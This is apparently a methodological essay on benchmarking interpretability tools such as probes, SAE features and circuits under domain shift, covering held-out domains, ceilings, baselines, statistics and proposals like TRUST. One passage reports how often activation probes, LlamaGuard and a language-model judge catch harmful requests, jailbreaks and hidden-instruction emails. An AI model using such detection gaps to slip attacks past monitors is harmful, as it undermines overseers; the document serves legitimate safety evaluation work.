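Nobody can combine existing results into a ranking of interpretability methods, because each study chose its own models, datasets, baselines and budgets. A benchmark uses the same choices for every method. The suites with known answers show that this is feasible, but few test more than a small shift. The main case to design for is a fitted tool that someone wants to use unchanged on new data, such as a probe or an SAE feature that detects whether a passage answers a question. Most of the design also applies to circuits and steering vectors.

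### The claim and the population

A benchmark needs a claim that a method could fail to support. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers use words such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different quantities, which makes results hard to compare across papers. They recommend stating the exact quantity of interest, the interventions it involves, and the rival explanations the evidence leaves open. The claim "This method finds the model's representation of answerability" specifies none of these. A testable version would be that a detector fitted to 2,000 labelled questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, then frozen, will rank answerable questions above unanswerable ones when users of the same model ask about their own documents.

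The last part of that claim names a target population. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) points out that an interpretation method may have a different target population from the AI system it interprets, because people ask for interpretations disproportionately often in high-stakes and borderline cases. An answerability detector, for example, matters most when a passage almost contains the answer, and a random sample of user questions may include few such cases. Sanchez and Yu suggest sampling at random within important subgroups or near the decision boundary. Benchmark examples are often not sampled at random, and organizers should then document which population the examples represent and why.

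### Whole domains, labelled by what changed

The test data should consist of whole domains not used for fitting, as in LODO, because a random split leaves dataset-specific cues in both the training and test data. The organizers also have to decide what counts as one domain. If the same language model wrote two datasets from one template, holding out only one of them makes transfer look too easy. Fomin warns that LODO understates the drop in performance in deployment when datasets share a method of construction. A cautious rule is to group datasets that share templates, authors or source texts and hold out the whole group.

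Fomin also suggests checking whether a classifier can tell the datasets apart. If it can't, they are probably too similar to count as separate domains, but success is only weak evidence that they are separate, because they may differ only in punctuation. Each domain needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, and someone has to read a sample to confirm that the label still means the same thing.

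The organizers should record what changed in each domain: the wording, format, length, language, source or type of the concept. Some domains should differ in only one respect, so that a loss has an identifiable cause, and others should combine changes. These invented AUROCs for a detector fitted to encyclopedia paragraphs, with the passage first, show why both are useful:

| | Passage first | Question first |
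|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia paragraphs | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Users' documents | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Changing the order lowers the score by 0.03 and changing the source lowers it by 0.05, but changing both lowers it by 0.23. Someone who tested the two shifts separately would expect a combined loss of about 0.08.

The mildest shift is a paraphrase. For interventions, Barez and colleagues propose a consistency score. Let $s(x')$ be the effect of the intervention on a paraphrase $x'$ of some prompt. The score for that prompt is

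$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[s(x')]}{\mathbb{E}[s(x')^2]},$$

and the final result averages this over prompts. Effects of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on three paraphrases give 0.86, while effects of 0.4 and −0.4 on two paraphrases give 0. The score ignores the size of the effect, so an intervention that always has the same tiny effect gets a perfect 1. It therefore needs the average effect beside it.

### Choosing settings without the test domains

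Choosing a method's settings, such as the layer, token position, SAE feature and threshold, by their scores on the test domains partly fits the method to those domains. Fomin reports choosing the layer and token position for his comparison of four models by average accuracy on the held-out datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the layer hardly affected the average, which was 82.3% at layer 27 and 81.8% at layer 31, but the token position had a large effect on individual datasets. Reading the final token before the model's reply, instead of the last token of the user's message, raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on a dataset of harmful requests but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a dataset of emails with hidden instructions.

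Selection of this kind also favours methods with more settings. Suppose 30 layers are equally good and each layer's average score has an independent random error of 0.03. The best-looking layer will appear about 0.06 better than it is. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real bias would be smaller. But searching through 131,000 SAE features gives a method many more chances to score well by luck than using a class-mean direction at a fixed layer.

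If there are enough domains, the organizers can prevent this with a nested version of LODO:

1. Set one test domain aside.
2. Hold out each remaining domain in turn, and score every combination of settings on it.
3. Keep the combination with the best average, and refit the tool on all the remaining domains.
4. Score the tool once on the test domain.
5. Repeat with each of the other domains as the test domain.

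With 17 domains, step 2 takes 17 × 16 = 272 fits for each combination that needs its own fit. Fomin's logistic regressions take minutes per held-out dataset, so this is practical for probes. For circuits and other methods that take a lot of compute, a fixed division into training, development and test domains is more realistic. The same division suits a claim about a tool fitted to a single source, because the development domains can be reserved for choosing settings.

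### A ceiling and several baselines

A low score on a new domain may reflect a poor search or a model that doesn't represent the property there. To help separate these, the organizers train a second detector on labelled examples from the test domain and score it on other examples from that domain. This is the ceiling. The share of the available performance that the frozen tool keeps is

$$\frac{S_{\text{frozen}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

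If a frozen detector has an AUROC of 0.62, the baseline is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.92, the detector keeps 29% of the available improvement over the baseline and misses most of the readable information. If the ceiling is 0.66, it keeps 75%, and a better search of the same kind would gain little.

A benchmark should compare SAE features with two ceilings: the best feature for the test domain and an ordinary probe trained on that domain. If both do well, the dictionary had a usable feature that the original search missed. If only the probe does well, the dictionary probably lacks a single feature for the property. For circuits, the ceiling is a circuit found on the new prompts, as in Rai, Geva and Yao's comparison. None of these ceilings can prove that the model has a general representation, because a detector trained on the test domain can use that domain's own shortcuts.

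The baselines serve different purposes. Random directions, or random circuits of the same size, show how much of a method's score can be reached without any search. An ordinary probe shows whether a more elaborate method is worth the extra effort. A text-only classifier shows whether the activations are needed at all. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the main reasons for standardizing evaluation and recommend random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes.

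Fomin's comparison with LlamaGuard, a text classifier from Meta, shows what a text-only baseline adds. He scored his probe on held-out datasets with a threshold of 0.9:

| | LlamaGuard | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Hidden instructions caught | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Averaging over the attacks would hide that the text classifier is far better at detecting the plainest attacks, which it was built to detect. A fair comparison also requires similar false-alarm rates. When Fomin asked a language model to judge the prompts, the model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions depending on his wording, with false-alarm rates between 1.4% and 18.9%. Choosing a weak wording or ignoring false alarms could make the probe look much better or much worse than the language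 model.

Forecasts of a model's behaviour should be compared with a baseline that uses only the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues point to neighbourhood invariance, which measures how consistently a model answers slightly altered versions of an input. They cite evidence that it stays informative on out-of-domain data where other methods fail. It requires no labels, only alterations that should leave the answer unchanged.

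### Equal budgets

A benchmark should give every method the same number of labels, including those used to choose settings. It should repeat the comparison with different numbers of labels, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, because the ranking can change. In Wu and Wei's study, for example, the more elaborate probe overtook the simpler one at about 9,100 labels.

Compute is harder to equalize. Training an SAE takes far more compute than fitting a probe, but researchers can reuse the SAE for any number of tasks. It therefore makes sense to report the one-time compute and the compute per task separately, and to limit only the second. Štefánik and colleagues run every entry to their competition on the same hardware, without an internet connection. This limits the compute an entry uses during testing, but not the compute entrants use to develop it.

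### A worked comparison

Suppose two methods, A and B, have followed these rules. Their AUROCs in this invented example are:

| | In-domain | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Mean of the three | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| B minus A | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

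A scores higher in-domain, but B scores higher both on average across the new domains and on the worst one. The average transfer gap is 0.25 for A and 0.07 for B.

To find out how reliable B's lead is, take the differences $d_1, \dots, d_n$ between the methods on the same domains. Their standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.17^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.10^2}{2}} \approx 0.148,$$

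and the standard error of the mean difference is $s/\sqrt{n} \approx 0.085$. With only three domains, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either method.

Even if one method had won in all three domains, that would have been weak evidence that it was better. If each method had an equal chance of winning in each domain, one of them would still win in all three a quarter of the time. A benchmark needs at least six domains for the probability of either method winning in all of them by chance to fall below 5%.

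With the same spread, about 14 domains would reduce the standard error to 0.04, since $(0.148/0.04)^2 \approx 13.7$. If the mean difference stayed at 0.11, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.20. More questions within the three original domains would hardly help if each already has several hundred, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between domains. The organizers can separately reduce variation between fits by fitting each method to several training samples and averaging the results.

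All of this assumes that the domains are a random sample from the target population, which is rarely true. Researchers usually take whatever public datasets are available, and several may have the same origin. If the 14 domains came in seven pairs, and the differences within a pair had a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much precision as nine independent domains. The standard error also doesn't account for kinds of domain missing from the sample. If the sample had no long documents, adding more short ones would make the result more precise but no more informative about long ones.

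Štefánik and colleagues will face a similar difficulty. To compare final entries, they plan to use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that exactly one of two entries gets right. If one entry alone is right in 30 cases and the other alone in 15, the test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The test treats the cases as independent, but many of them share a problem, so resampling whole problems would give a more accurate margin of error.

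### Which scores to report

Readers need the score for every domain, because their own data may resemble one domain more than the others. If 90% of a user's questions resembled Domain 1 and the rest were split evenly between the other two, A would average 0.87 and B 0.84, so A would be the better choice despite its lower unweighted average. The worst score matters more when an attacker can choose the kind of input. It tends to fall as organizers add domains, so it is comparable only between methods tested on the same domains.

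AUROC doesn't test a threshold, so B could still fail as a monitor. The organizers should therefore set each method's threshold on the development domains, for instance so that the method flags 1% of answerable questions, and keep it fixed. For each test domain, they would then report the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions flagged.

In Fomin's benchmark, which method ranks higher depends on how the results are summarized. On Llama 3.1 8B, he compared his linear probe with a small neural network at a threshold of 0.5. The network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 held-out datasets, the probe was more accurate on four, and they tied on two. But the probe had the higher average accuracy, 80.6% against 79.7%, mainly because it caught 71.4% of the attacks in the email dataset and the network caught 45.8%. By the formula above, the 0.9-point difference has a standard error of about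 1.8, so even 17 datasets are too few to show which method is better on average. The probe's lead looks clear in pooled AUROC, 0.912 against 0.841, but that measure mixes scores from classifiers that may use different scales.

### Hidden domains that the organizers replace

A fixed benchmark encourages overfitting, even if its test data are secret. To limit this, Štefánik and colleagues use new problems for half of their benchmark, cap the number of submissions, and plan to report separate scores for published and unpublished problems. But their competition's leaderboard shows results on the private test set in real time, so entrants can still learn which changes improve their scores.

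Even if the cases were independent, each accuracy measured on this small test set would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If a team submitted 50 equally good variants with independent errors, the top variant's score would overstate its true accuracy by almost 7 points. Real variants make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect. The organizers could avoid most of this overstatement by using one set of hidden domains for the leaderboard and another, scored only once, for the final ranking.

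A transfer benchmark's hidden test data should also come from domains that entrants haven't seen. Hidden examples of a familiar kind, like most of MIB's private test data, don't expose shortcuts.

Hidden domains also become less useful as tests over time, because researchers publish and build on the methods that did well on them. After each round, the organizers could release the old test domains as development data and collect new ones. Scores from different years would then not be comparable, since the new domains may be easier or harder. If entrants submit code, as they do for MIB and the AIMO competition, the organizers can rerun earlier methods on the new domains. Rerunning methods takes compute, and collecting and checking new domains takes a lot of human time.

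### TRUST and other proposals

Sanchez and Yu's framework, TRUST, is the most explicit recent proposal to make transfer part of how researchers grade interpretation methods. It has five tiers:

1. *Task-aligned foundations.* The AI system predicts accurately, the interpretation reflects how the system works, and the result is useful to particular people for a particular task.
2. *Rigorous epistemic grounding.* Independent experts can check the interpretations at a realistic cost, preferably without knowing which are real and which are controls.
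3. *Unifying semantic understanding.* Similar inputs receive similar interpretations, and people from different fields understand them in the same way.
4. *Scope transferability.* The method works beyond the dataset and context in which researchers developed it.
5. *Targeted prospective validation.* The interpretation leads to a new experiment or intervention, and the outcome confirms it.

The fourth tier has three parts. Researchers should test the method on at least dozens of varied tasks, as they did with early supervised learning, instead of the handful of specific examples that Sanchez and Yu consider typical of interpretability. They should use the results to state where the method applies. They should also test it in realistic settings with known answers, such as simulated data, before relying on it where the answers are unknown.

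Sanchez and Yu illustrate the tiers with four methods. Iterative random forests (iRF) look for stable interactions between variables, such as genes that jointly affect a heart condition. CD-T finds circuits of attention heads, here in a language model that reads pathology reports. SPEX masks parts of a prompt to find combinations of words that jointly affect a model's answer. Generative causal testing (GCT) uses language models to describe what a brain region responds to, then tests the description by scanning people while they listen to or read stories written to activate that region.

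| What the tier covers | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Expert checks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Shared understanding | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Transfer | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Prospective validation | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

None of the four gets the top grade for transfer. Even iRF, which Sanchez and Yu call a gold standard, has only three biological studies and some simulations supporting it. SPEX can work with any model because it needs only the outputs, but researchers have tested it on only a few datasets.

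The grades are judgements without numerical cut-offs, and Yu co-authored the original papers on all four methods. Sanchez and Yu describe their assessments of the three methods other than iRF as brief demonstrations. The table therefore illustrates the tiers better than it compares the methods. It doesn't include probes, SAEs or steering vectors.

The fourth tier also tests something different from the comparison of A and B. CD-T earns partial credit because researchers have run it on several kinds of transformer and text. This shows that the procedure works in new settings, but not that a circuit found on pathology reports would explain the model's behaviour on other documents. A method could pass with dozens of tasks even if every interpretation it produced failed outside its own dataset. A benchmark for frozen tools would test for such failures.

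Similarly, the framework of Barez and colleagues doesn't list transfer among its five dimensions, which are whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, stability, causal validity, and usefulness to people. Paraphrases do appear under stability, and the advice for probes includes checking coverage under different distributions. Testing each dimension on held-out domains would be more useful than adding a sixth dimension for transfer, because an explanation can lose its causal validity on new data while remaining easy to understand.

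### Formal standards

The published summaries of formal standards don't mention a transfer test. The summary of ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability and interpretability, describes "approaches and methods that can be used" to meet the aims of groups such as industry, academia and policymakers. That wording suggests a set of options rather than a required test, though a summary may not mention every requirement.

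The engineering association IEEE approved a guide to explainable AI in February 2024, and its scope includes evaluating the performance of explanation methods. IEEE is also developing a stricter document, the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which is meant to define the mandatory and optional requirements a system must meet to count as partially or strongly explainable. IEEE approved that project in November 2025, so the working group could still include a transfer requirement.

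### Objections to a common benchmark

A benchmark can compare interpretability methods on a use they share, with a separate ranking for each use. A single overall ranking may be unfair to most methods because their aims differ. Barez and colleagues accept that the aims differ but argue that the methods should still be compared. Researchers grade SAEs, circuits and steering vectors by different measures, but people can use all three to steer a model, and anyone who wants to do that has to choose between them. Ranking by shared use leaves out uses for which nobody has labels in advance, such as finding a problem that no one suspected. SAEs might be most valuable for finding such problems, and a low rank as detectors would not be evidence against that. Tests with planted behaviours, like AuditBench, are better suited to evaluating methods for these uses.

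A second difficulty is that "out-of-domain" has no natural boundary. Every test example differs from the training data in some way, and the organizers decide which differences count. The comparison can still be fair if every method is tested on the same split and the organizers publish what changed. They can also group the data in several ways to check how much the result depends on their choice. Fomin, for instance, held out whole categories of attack as well as single datasets. The choice matters little if B beats A under every reasonable grouping. If the winner changes, the organizers should report that instead of a single ranking.

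Some explanations are useful even if they don't transfer. An engineer who investigates why a model complied with one harmful prompt may only need to explain that case, and it would be wrong to mark the explanation down for failing elsewhere. But the engineer will probably want to use the explanation to fix the model, and the fix has to work on similar prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that some edits to models stop working when the prompt is paraphrased. A transfer test is appropriate once someone relies on the explanation beyond the original case.

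The most serious objection is that the model may use different mechanisms on different inputs, as suggested by circuits that depend on a sentence template. A method that correctly describes one mechanism would then lose points on inputs that use another. The ceiling helps to identify such cases but doesn't remove the penalty. A better solution is to let each method state in advance which inputs its explanation covers, much as TRUST asks for limits of use. The organizers would then score how accurate the explanation is on those inputs and what share of the target population they make up. Suppose one circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on the 60% of prompts it claims to cover, and another has 0.7 on all of them. Which is better depends on the purpose, but users can see the trade-off. Small models with two planted mechanisms could test whether methods state these limits correctly.

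Finally, comparable scores may not measure what they are meant to measure. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) discusses this problem for AI-generated interpretations of texts and history, but the argument also applies to benchmarks for interpretability tools. Jing describes an evaluation as valid only within a "contract" that fixes its materials, tasks, criteria, permitted inferences and conditions of failure. The error is to cite a genuine pass as grounds for a stronger claim without new evidence. For example, if B won on 14 domains, someone might cite the result as proof that B had found the model's representation of answerability. The benchmark would have shown only that B's detector ranks questions well on those domains, possibly by using a shortcut that all 14 share.

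Organizers can make this error less likely by publishing the conclusions the scores support next to the scores themselves. For B, these might include "ranks answerable questions above unanswerable ones in domains like these" but not "the model uses this direction to decide whether to answer". Supporting the second claim would require an intervention on new prompts, with its own baselines and ceiling. Someone who just wants a working detector, as the pragmatic view of interpretability recommends, needs only the first claim.
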